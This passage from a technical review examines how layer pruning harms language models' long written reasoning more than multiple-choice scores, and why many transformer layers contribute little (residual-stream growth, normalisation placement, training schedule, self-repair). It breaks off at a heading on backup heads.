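A pruned model may still contain an answer that it no longer writes. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) took questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both when choosing from options and when writing the answer itself, then deleted half the model's weights with Wanda. For 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English ones, the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. The first token of the right answer had typically slipped to third or fourth place in the model's ranking. Across nine languages, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always wrote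 its top-ranked token. When it sampled ten answers per question, at least one was right for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after.

Some of these failures are also milder than they sound. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the unpruned model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as wrong. In the smaller Qwen3 models, however, pruning reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions at least as much as on written answers, so those models probably lost knowledge.

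### How small errors add up

A long answer needs many steps to go right. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the errors are independent and the model never corrects them, then an answer of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$. Pruning that lowers accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99% would barely change the score on a one-step test, but it would cut success on a 100-step problem from 90% ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$) to 37% ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

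Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate the length at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 steps at 99.9%.

Real errors aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate later turns became, except in models that reason at length before answering. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long outputs, also found that error rates generally rise with length. But models sometimes correct themselves, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small fraction of tokens accounts for most of the risk. The formula explains why long answers are prone to error, but it can't be used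 to predict how far a particular model's score will fall.

### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and their accuracy usually rises with the number of tokens they may use, an effect called test-time scaling. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it survives pruning in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and in s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They removed one to three layers by deleting those with the lowest Block Influence, deleting backwards from the second-last layer, or merging neighbouring layers. They then allowed the models between 512 and 8,192 thinking tokens per problem.

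Deleting layers from Qwen3-8B by Block Influence lowered its MMLU score gradually, but its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition for strong school students, fell to near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. Averaged over three pruning methods, the model with one layer removed scored 35.2% on AIME24 with 512 thinking tokens and 44.8% with 8,192. With two layers removed, those scores fell to 7.8% and 14.8%. The s1.1-7B model was more fragile. After it lost two layers, extra thinking no longer helped and sometimes lowered its score.

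The effect of removing a single layer is less clear. Wang and colleagues say that AIME24 accuracy collapsed after one deletion in their comparison with MMLU, but they also report that Qwen3-8B largely kept its gains from longer thinking after losing one layer. The results may differ because different layers were removed. When they used Block Influence to choose the one layer to delete, 40% of the model's outputs got stuck repeating the same string, compared with 3% when they merged layers instead and 10% in the unpruned model.

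Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions did not restore test-time scaling. It helped most when two or three layers had been removed, but the model still performed far below the original, and the gap widened as the thinking budget grew. Fine-tuning stopped nearly all the verbatim repetition, so repetition can't have been the whole problem. On one AIME24 question, the pruned s1.1-7B correctly found that the prime it needed was 17, then kept repeating one sentence. After fine-tuning, it wrote a fluent solution but chose 11, based on the false claim that 625 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11 (it leaves 9). Wang and colleagues leave open whether retraining on a much larger scale would work.

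### Arithmetic and brackets

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, looked for simpler abilities whose loss might explain such failures. They deleted about a quarter of the layers from several chat models, then healed each model by training it on answers written by its unpruned version. The table shows how much of their original scores two of the models kept when Block Influence was used to choose which layers to delete. The row for MMLU above guessing is calculated from the paper's results, after subtracting the 25% that a model would score by guessing.

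| Share of original score kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven multiple-choice tests, average | 90% | 81% |
| Four written tests, average | 63% | 47% |
| MMLU, above guessing | 97% | 31% |
| GSM8K | 76% | 33% |

Llama shows the expected gap between the two formats. Qwen's MMLU score fell from about 74% to 40%, a large loss of general knowledge that its average doesn't reflect. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, Qwen lost about as much on MMLU as on GSM8K.

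Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from writing a long solution by giving the models 200 prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checking only the first token of the answer. The possible answers were the ten digits, so guessing would score about 10%. Average accuracy across three models fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered to 51.1% after healing. Qwen went from 96% to 37% and back to 74%. When Qwen had to write its answer out, the figures were 80%, 22% and 59%. Writing adds errors at every stage, but accumulated errors can't explain the drop in first-token accuracy.

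They found similar damage to bracket tracking, which a model needs to write code. They built 200 Python expressions that each lacked one closing bracket and asked Qwen for the missing one. Accuracy was 85% before pruning, 40% after and 49.5% after healing. In separate experiments that removed one layer at a time, deleting layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of unmatched brackets in its code.

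Weak arithmetic explains only part of the loss on GSM8K. Shrestha and colleagues had another language model classify 100 wrong answers from the unpruned Qwen and 100 from the healed one. The number with only calculation errors rose from 14 to 23, while the number with logic errors went from 67 to 66. But the healed model got about 71% of the problems wrong, compared with 11% for the original. As a share of all problems, answers with logic errors rose from about 7% to 47%, and those with only calculation errors rose from about 1.5% to 16%. Most of the newly failed problems therefore contain a mistake in the reasoning.

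In their most favourable test of recovery, they retrained all the weights of the pruned models on solutions to GSM8K's own training problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to at most 51.5%, compared with 79.3% unpruned, and Qwen's from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. The unpruned models generated the training solutions, which were 86.0% correct for Llama and 94.3% for Qwen, so bad examples are unlikely to be the main cause of the remaining gap. Training the pruned Qwen on a million general responses, about ten times the usual amount, raised its GSM8K score from 33% to 54% of the unpruned model's. But its results fell on summarisation and on one of the two programming tests, so its average over the four written tests hardly changed.

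Nvidia used much more retraining to make Minitron, deleting half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and retraining the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned the public version further and measured 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. Its first-token arithmetic also remained poor. However, Nvidia reports better results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions, which the public version did not receive. Shrestha and colleagues therefore treat the case as suggestive and state that their experiments do not show that recovery is impossible.

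Lighter pruning does much less harm. With two of its 28 layers deleted, Qwen kept 88–95% of its GSM8K score after healing, depending on which two were deleted.

### How a layer's apparent role depends on the test

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two compared the likelihoods of given answers, and under both of them only the earliest layers seemed to matter. The third had the model write until it reached an answer, and removing middle or deep layers then caused substantial losses. Since the questions were identical, the deep layers' importance in the third case must come from the demands of writing an answer. (Gromov and colleagues saw no early drop when their pruned models reasoned in writing on MMLU,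 but they had healed those models.)

Which layers matter also depends on the task. On HellaSwag, deleting an early layer of Llama lowered the score by up to 30 points, while deleting a later one had almost no effect. Looking up a value in a list of pairs also depended on the first few layers. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, deleting an early or middle layer lowered the score by up to 6 points. On GSM8K, where the model writes its solution, deleting a single layer of Qwen3-8B, such as layer 6, 23 or 35, could cause a large loss, over 50 points in the worst cases.

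Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval and knowledge sit mainly in shallow layers and reasoning in deeper ones. Their tasks don't fully support this, because the main reasoning test required the model to write and the knowledge tests mostly did not. They also identify a few "reasoning heads" in layer 35, attention heads that each lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points when removed individually. But layer 35 is the model's last, where damage could disrupt any written output. Removing the same heads while the model writes short factual answers would show whether their role is specific to reasoning.

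### A reasoning module or a fragile task?

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that deleting a critical layer lowers mathematics scores by 60–80%, while the largest drops on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, are 10–30%. The paper infers that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers, but the same pattern could arise without any specialised layer. Suppose deleting a layer lowers accuracy on every kind of step from 99% to 95%. Accuracy on a one-step factual question then falls by 4 percentage points, while accuracy on a mathematics problem that requires 20 correct steps falls from 82% to 36%.

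Pruning can do more damage when the same task is made harder. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, pruned Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, and varied the difficulty of MMLU without changing its subject matter. The model could lose its smallest 14% of weights with no drop in accuracy when the prompt included five worked examples, but not when it included none. Adding more answer options also increased the damage. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that small weights hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks, but harder questions may just leave less margin for error.

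The arithmetic test controls for length but not for difficulty. The healed Qwen kept 74% of its above-chance accuracy on first-token arithmetic and 31% on MMLU. The unpruned model had scored 96% on arithmetic and 74% on MMLU, so the harder test lost more, even though the easier one was mathematical. Llama kept 97% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and about 80% on first-token arithmetic, but the unpruned model had scored lower on arithmetic. Llama's MMLU score therefore hid a real loss of arithmetic, and some of what appeared redundant supported an ability that MMLU did not test. Neither model's results establish that a separate part of the network does the reasoning.

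A better control would delete the same layers and compare mathematics with another subject, such as history, on questions that the unpruned model answers equally accurately, with length and scoring also matched. If mathematics is only more fragile, matching should remove most of the difference, and the deletions that most harm one subject should also most harm the other. If some layers specialise in mathematics, deleting them should still harm mathematics more, while deleting certain other layers should harm history more. Difficulty alone can't easily produce this reversal, which is called a double dissociation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a double dissociation between neurons for language and neurons for physical reasoning.

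The experimenter should also delete equally large random sets of components, to check that the effect depends on which ones are missing. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), switching off one type of attention weight in the first 13 layers of a small Gemma model cut its average response length from 27.4 to 2.9, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen weights left it at 27.3.

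## Why do many layers contribute so little?

In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a residual stream that grows with depth, so an output of a given size changes the stream proportionally less in later layers. This explains part of the redundancy in depth, and training explains another part, since two models with the same design and final loss can differ in how much they use their later layers.

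### How the residual stream grows

Most current language models rescale the input of each sublayer to a standard size, which is called pre-layer normalisation (Pre-LN). This changes only the copy that enters the sublayer, not the residual stream itself. Before training, sublayer outputs are therefore about the same size at every depth, while the stream they are added to grows with depth.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the rate of growth from a simple assumption, that each layer adds a vector $h_l$ of length 1 in a random direction, independent of the others. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such vectors are almost perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up:

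$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big\lVert \sum_{l=1}^{L} h_l \Big\rVert^2\Big] = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h_l\rVert^2\big] = L .$$

After $L$ updates the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. If the token's original vector counts as the first update and the layers are numbered from 1, the stream has length $\sqrt{\ell}$ when it enters layer $\ell$. A perpendicular update of length 1 then turns it by

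$$\theta_\ell = \arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}} .$$

Layer 4 turns the stream by about 27 degrees and layer 64 by about 7 degrees. Layer 64 would need an output four times as long to turn the stream by 27 degrees. *ResiDual* (2023) makes a similar assumption and finds that adding one more layer to a Pre-LN model of $N$ layers changes the output by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights. But most developers use weight decay, which discourages such growth by pulling all weights towards zero (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*). *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) also attributes the poor use of deep layers to the combination of a growing residual stream and weight decay.

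This argument is limited because every update in the simple model has the same weight in the final sum. With 80 layers, removing one layer's own term turns the final vector by about 6 degrees, whether the term came from layer 4 or layer 64. Layer 4 matters more than layer 64 only because 76 later layers compute their outputs from a stream that includes its contribution.

Growth also makes neighbouring states of the stream look alike even if every layer does something new. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarise the similarity between a model's layer states in one number, which is 1 if all the states are equivalent and $L$ if they are unrelated. For a stream built from completely unrelated updates of equal size, it is

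$$\frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which stays below 2 however many layers there are. Models with 7 billion or more weights and 32 to 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30. Most of the 16 models tested scored 20–44% below the formula, mainly because their updates were correlated. Block Influence and angular distance, the measures that Men and colleagues and Gromov and colleagues used to choose layers, also compare states of the stream. A high similarity is therefore weak evidence that a layer is idle until someone deletes the layer and measures the damage.

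### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trace the weakness of deep layers to Pre-LN. Their argument concerns the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in a layer's input changes its output. For a Pre-LN sublayer $f$ it is

$$I + \frac{\partial f(\mathrm{LN}(x))}{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x},$$

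where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalisation and the identity matrix $I$ comes from the stream passing through unchanged. Normalisation divides the stream by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so the second term shrinks as the stream grows. If that term vanishes, any change in the input passes straight through the layer.

They assume that the stream's vectors and the weights follow independent normal distributions with mean zero. Under this assumption, the variance $\sigma^2$ grows at least linearly with depth and at most exponentially. The derivative of the last layer's output with respect to the first layer's input then satisfies

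$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_L}{\partial x_1}\right\rVert_2 \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\left(1+\frac{A}{\sigma_{\ell}}+\frac{B}{\sigma_{\ell}^2}\right),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. If the variance grows exponentially, the fractions shrink so fast that the product stays below a fixed limit at any depth. Sun and colleagues conclude that the deepest layers of a very deep model are close to identity maps, which return their input unchanged.

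This conclusion depends on the exponential case, which is only an upper limit. In their formula, each layer multiplies the variance by about $1+1/\sigma$, so $\sigma^2$ becomes $\sigma^2+\sigma$. The standard deviation then rises by about one half per layer, so the variance grows with the square of depth, which is too slow to keep the product below a fixed limit. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives even slower, linear growth for Pre-LN models. The assumption of independence is also doubtful for a trained model, because training adapts the weights to the inputs. Finally, a Jacobian close to the identity doesn't prove that a layer has no effect, because a layer that added the same large vector to every input would have the identity as its Jacobian.

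The experiments support Sun and colleagues better than the theorem does. In Llama-2-7B, the measured Jacobians approach the identity with depth. Sun and colleagues also trained two models of 130 million weights that differed only in where they applied normalisation. In the Pre-LN model, they could remove most single layers after the first with almost no loss on ARC-Easy, the science test. The other model used post-layer normalisation (Post-LN), which rescales the stream itself after each addition. In that model, removing an early layer did little harm, but removing a deep one hurt performance. BERT-Large, an older model that also uses Post-LN, showed the same pattern.

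The two small models differed only in the position of the normalisation, so that position must affect which layers are redundant. But the Post-LN model also had redundant layers, at the opposite end of the network, so a growing residual stream can't be the only cause of redundancy.

### Skipping and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues tested eight GPT-2 and Pythia models by deleting one layer at a time or swapping two adjacent layers, without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so some adjacent layers contribute something that doesn't depend much on their order.

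Deleting layers did the most damage at the two ends of the network. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and Lad and colleagues infer that this layer finishes turning a token into a vector the other layers can use. *DepthBench* (2026), which compares several designs for the residual stream, also found that the first few layers matter in almost every architecture.

Lad and colleagues propose that a model works in four stages. Some of their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there.

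| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deletion does severe damage |
| Feature engineering | Work out meanings from the context | A simple classifier can best tell the senses of a word apart at middle layers, while the logit lens still gives uncertain predictions |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn meanings into candidates for the next token | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear from about mid-depth |
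| Residual sharpening | Remove candidates that don't fit | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens become more common, and MLP outputs grow |

These stages would explain why swapping two neighbouring layers does so little harm, because neighbours usually belong to the same stage. For the same reason, such swaps can't test the idea properly. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, swapped blocks of different lengths in a 24-layer model. Swapping single layers again did little harm except near the input, but accuracy fell quickly as the blocks got longer, and swapping blocks of eight layers reduced it to chance. Distant layers therefore aren't interchangeable, which supports some division into stages, though not necessarily these four.

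Self-repair could also explain the tolerance for a single deletion, in which case the deleted layer was doing useful work.

### What the second half of a model does

Csordás and colleagues studied how layers affect one another in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, mostly using ten problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics test. They first compared the length of each layer's output with that of the stream. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half and dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention sublayers, before rising again in the last few layers. Outputs tended to cancel part of what was already in the stream in much of the first half, and to reinforce it after the middle. If the stream grew randomly, the ratio would decline gradually, so the abrupt change must come from something the model learned.

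They then skipped one layer $s$ and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. If $u_\ell$ is the normal output of layer $\ell$ and $\bar{u}_\ell$ its output when layer $s$ is missing, the effect is

$$\frac{\lVert u_\ell-\bar{u}_\ell\rVert_2}{\lVert u_\ell\rVert_2}.$$

A value of 0 means that layer $\ell$ doesn't depend on layer $s$. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest value over all tokens and prompts, to catch dependencies that appear only occasionally.

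Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the later layers' outputs much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the model's prediction for the current token about as much. This suggests that the late layers are necessary but work largely independently of each other.

By contrast, when Csordás and colleagues skipped a late layer only at earlier positions in the text, the computations at later positions hardly changed, apart from a few special layers near the top. Some decline in this effect is unavoidable in higher layers, because attention in a given layer can use only what the layers below it have computed for earlier tokens. In an 80-layer model, a result from layer 70 can reach later tokens only through the ten layers above it. Layer 45 has 35 layers above it, so the weak effect there is more surprising.

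The logit lens showed a change at about the same depth, where intermediate predictions began to agree much more with the final one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mostly refines the probabilities for the next token instead of computing results for later use. This fits the finding that pruned models often keep their multiple-choice scores but fail at long written answers. A late layer can affect the rest of a solution through the tokens the model writes, even if the layer's internal output hardly reaches later positions.

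They also asked what a deeper model does with its extra layers. They trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to each layer of the larger Qwen2.5 14B. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the smaller model's states should predict those layers poorly. Instead, each layer of the larger model matched best with the smaller model's layer at the same relative depth, such as a quarter or halfway through. The deeper model seems to spread similar work over more, smaller steps.

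The maps show which layers correspond best, but they don't rule out additional computation in the larger model. They also cover only one pair of models, both from the same family. The extra steps are useful. Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones generally scored higher, even after controlling for other aspects of size.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If each layer built on the results of the one before, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They used only 20 examples for each level, so they could have missed a small effect.

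Some predictions appear to need more layers than others. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) traced predictions through four models of up to 8 billion weights, using a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. Punctuation and words such as "the" tended to become the top-ranked prediction in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. When an answer had several tokens, as in "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the rest.

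On multiple-choice questions, the models moved the valid options to the top of the ranking in the first half of their layers and settled on one of them in the second half. To check this without the lens, Gupta and colleagues copied the residual stream from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. This confirms that the model fixes the set of possible answers partway through, though it doesn't show where the model works out which one is right.

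Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty more directly in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, using family stories in which the model had to combine a known number of relationships. Some larger pretrained models reached a plausible answer in fewer layers when the chain of relationships was short. As the chain got longer, models generally used more layers to combine information from different tokens. These effects were limited in pretrained models and clearer after fine-tuning on the task, especially when the fine-tuning didn't have to preserve general language ability.

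These results are partly compatible with a fixed depth score. A prediction can settle early on an easy token while the remaining layers still adjust its probability. The late layers are almost redundant for that token but not for harder ones, so a score averaged over many tokens can make a layer look less important than it sometimes is. On multi-step problems the disagreement is small, since Curth and colleagues found only weak effects before fine-tuning. The stronger effects after fine-tuning show that a transformer can adjust its depth to the problem, although ordinary pretraining teaches it to do so only a little.

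### Composition, smooth refinement or averaging

The idea that a deep network might behave like a collection of shallow ones comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks whose blocks, like the layers of a transformer, add their outputs to a running state. For two blocks, the final state is

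$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big).$$

With two blocks, the input can pass through both, only the first, only the second, or neither, which makes four paths. With $n$ blocks there are $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact.

Deleting any layer from a conventional 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance, because the only path ran through that layer. In a residual network with 54 blocks and 110 layers, deleting almost any single block made no noticeable difference, and the error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted. Most of the gradient during training came from paths only 10 to 34 layers long. Veit and colleagues compare the residual network to an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose predictions are averaged. The comparison is loose, since the paths share weights and the second block, $f_2$, acts on the sum $y_0+f_1(y_0)$ rather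 than on each term separately.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging with two other accounts of how language models use their layers. The accounts make different predictions about the updates and about how fast the loss falls as depth increases.

| Account | What the layers do | Updates in a deeper model | Loss due to limited depth $L$ |
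|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Each builds more abstract features from the previous layer's results | Early layers stay the same, and new ones add further steps | Depends on the data |
| Smooth refinement | Each takes a small step along one smooth path | Smaller, with neighbouring steps in similar directions | Proportional to $1/L^3$ after full training |
| Averaging | Many make similar estimates with different errors | Smaller, with neighbouring steps only weakly related | Proportional to $1/L$ |

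The two predicted rates come from adding up the layers' errors. Under averaging, each of $L$ layers contributes an error proportional to $1/L$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number, and the total error is proportional to $\sqrt{L}\cdot 1/L = 1/\sqrt{L}$. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the added loss is proportional to $1/L$. Under smooth refinement, each layer approximates a short piece of a curve with a straight step and makes an error proportional to $1/L^2$. The same calculation gives a total error proportional to $1/L^{3/2}$ and an added loss proportional to $1/L^3$.

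To see how real models compare, Liu and colleagues split the loss $\mathcal{L}$ into separate parts for width $m$ (the length of the residual stream vector), depth $L$ and the amount of training data $D$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}}+\frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}}+\frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}}+\mathcal{L}_0 .$$

The last term is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. They fitted this formula to about 200 results from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained at many sizes. The depth exponent $\alpha_L$ came out at $1.2\pm0.3$, close to the 1 that averaging predicts and far from 3. With an exponent of 1.2, doubling the number of layers cuts the depth part of the loss to about 44% of its previous value, compared with 12.5% for an exponent of 3.

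The updates gave evidence against composition. In Pythia-410M, 99.6% of tokens changed by similar small amounts in most of the middle layers. The other 0.4%, usually the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn per middle layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. If the layers worked by composition, deeper models should keep the same early steps and add new ones.

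Neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, which counts against smooth refinement, where each step points in nearly the same direction as the next. Liu and colleagues reproduced the contrast by training small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer one. When all 128 layers had the same weights, the network's states followed a smooth path, and the fitted exponent approached 3 after enough training. When the layers had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1, and the imitating networks had small, even and nearly perpendicular updates, much like those in language models.

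An exponent near 1 isn't decisive on its own, because the networks imitating a smooth path also started near 1 and reached 3 only late in training. Perpendicular updates are ambiguous too, because they would also occur if every layer wrote something different into the residual stream. The updates resemble those in the small averaging networks, which makes averaging more plausible but doesn't prove it.

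A perfect average would also degrade gradually as layers were removed. Removing 8 of 32 equally good layers would raise the depth part of the loss by a third, whereas Gromov and colleagues saw the loss jump suddenly if they didn't heal the model. Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker kind of composition that could explain this jump, in which groups of layers have different functions and averaging happens within each group. Deleting a few layers from a group would then do little harm, but deleting the whole group would remove its function. These groups are close to the four stages that Lad and colleagues describe.

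Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, give the strongest evidence against treating layers as independent. For layers $i$ and $j$, they measure how much layer $i$ changes the output of layer $j$:

$$\delta_{ij}(x) = f_j\big(x+f_i(x)\big)-f_j(x).$$

A similar formula for larger groups isolates the computation that occurs only when all the layers in the group are present. This quantity was tracked through the training of seven models with up to 7 billion weights. For pairs of adjacent layers, its size relative to the later layer's output rose from 0.30–0.43 at the earliest measurement to 0.52–0.80 at the end. For groups of six, it rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40.

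Removing this joint component from the stream raised perplexity more than removing a random vector of the same length, for every model and group size. A random vector is a weak comparison, because most random directions in the stream probably carry little information. Still, the increase during training shows that the layers learn to depend on one another. In Pythia-410M, this dependence became concentrated in the early part of the network's interior. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers in the first half build on each other, while those in the second half mostly don't.

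### Models trained differently

Changing how a model is trained would make little difference to the redundancy if residual connections alone caused it. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and counted their useful layers. They replaced each layer with the linear map that best reproduced its output, and counted the layer as useful if this raised the loss by more than 10%.

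| Layers | Useful layers | Weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0.9 billion | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 1.2 billion | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 1.7 billion | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 2.3 billion | 13.47 |

The deepest model, with 32 layers, has 20 more layers than the smallest but only six more useful ones. Elsewhere the paper gives the useful share as 0.75 for 12 layers and 0.53 for 32, which doesn't match the table exactly but shows the same decline. The test detects nonlinear work, so a layer that fails it may still do linear work that the model needs. The other 14 layers of the deepest model may therefore not be safe to delete.

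Muhtar and colleagues then made four changes to the training or the architecture that they group under sparsity, meaning that fewer weights, connections or components take part in each computation. All four reduced the variance of the final layer's output and raised the share of useful layers.

| Change | Useful share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0 to 0.1 | 75% to 81% | 15.63 to 14.83 |
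| Training texts from 256 to 2,048 tokens | 69% to 81% | 18.51 to 14.51 |
| Attention heads that share some of their weights | 81% to 87% | 14.52 to 14.47 |
| Mixture of experts, with 1 billion weights active per token | 81% to 94% | 14.52 to 13.82 |

The first result complicates the claim that weight decay causes poor depth use, because a moderate amount helped. However, a value of 1.0 lowered the useful share to 69%, and a value of 3.0 ruined the model. Variance kept falling at these values, so low variance alone doesn't make layers useful. The mixture-of-experts model had 7 billion weights in total, so its advantage may partly come from its size.

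In a final experiment, Muhtar and colleagues doubled the layers from 16 to 32 while keeping the number of weights at 1.2 billion. The share of useful layers fell from 75% to 53%, and average accuracy on two tests fell by half a point. This extra redundancy isn't an inevitable result of having 32 layers, because longer training texts, stronger weight decay, shared attention weights and experts brought the share back to 75%, or about 24 useful layers instead of 17. The 32-layer model then scored over four points higher than the 16-layer model.

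Whether a model has all its layers from the start of training also affects how much the late ones contribute. Kapl and colleagues compared ordinary training with depth growth, which starts with a shallow model and repeatedly inserts copies of its middle layers. The copies diverge as training continues. In their experiments with 24-layer models of 1.7 billion weights, the ordinarily trained model reached its final accuracy on a simple reasoning task by layer 18. Models grown four layers at a time kept improving until the last layer, and skipping their late layers did more harm.

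The model grown with the better of two methods had the same loss on new text as the ordinary model (1.96), but it scored 18.6% on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model. Architecture, data and final loss were the same, so the difference in how the two models use their depth must come from the training schedule.

The grown model used its late layers more but still had some redundancy. Kapl and colleagues could swap four-layer blocks in the middle of it with less damage than in the ordinary model, so those blocks still did similar work. But reversing the order of four layers often hurt the grown model badly, particularly where the reversal crossed the boundary between two blocks. Its layers had distinct roles within a block, and the blocks repeated those roles, so a model can have both specialised layers and redundant blocks.

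Reducing the growth of the stream has had less consistent results. Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, and reported lower training loss in models from 130 million to 7 billion weights. Kapl and colleagues found that it did not improve depth use, and their scaled model reached its best performance even earlier than the ordinary one. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tests models of up to 512 layers. Those with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while those with ordinary Pre-LN improved up to 256. A method that widens the stream did better than both at every depth. The growth itself may therefore be less harmful than Sun and colleagues suppose.

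The best place for normalisation also depends on the training schedule. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) found almost the same loss for Pre-LN (2.7603) and Post-LN (2.7607) when all layers were trained together. When layers were added gradually, Post-LN did better, with a loss of 2.7330 against 2.7658 for Pre-LN.

Redundancy in depth therefore comes partly from training and is not an unavoidable result of stacking layers. It is uncertain how much of it training causes in the largest models, because Kapl and colleagues trained models with at most 1.7 billion weights, while Csordás and colleagues found such a weak second half in a model with 70 billion.

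## Do other components make up for a removed one?

Other components often make up for a removed one, at least in part, an effect called self-repair. When an attention head is removed, some of the self-repair comes from other heads that start to perform its function, some from components that normally counteract its output and now do so less, and some from the final normalisation, which rescales the remaining output.

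### Direct and total effect

A component's direct effect on a token is the amount that its own output adds to that token's logit. The final residual stream is a sum of outputs, so each component's share is easy to compute:

$$\mathrm{DE}_c = \frac{w \cdot c}{S},$$

where $c$ is the component's output, $w$ is the row of the final matrix for that token, and $S$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it recompute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

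$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_c .$$

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.8. The self-repair is $-0.8-(-2.0)=1.2$, so the rest of the model compensates for 60% of the head's contribution.

The difference can also be negative. Early layers add almost nothing directly to the final logits, but later layers depend on their output, so ablating them does far more damage than removing their direct effect alone would.

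### Backup heads

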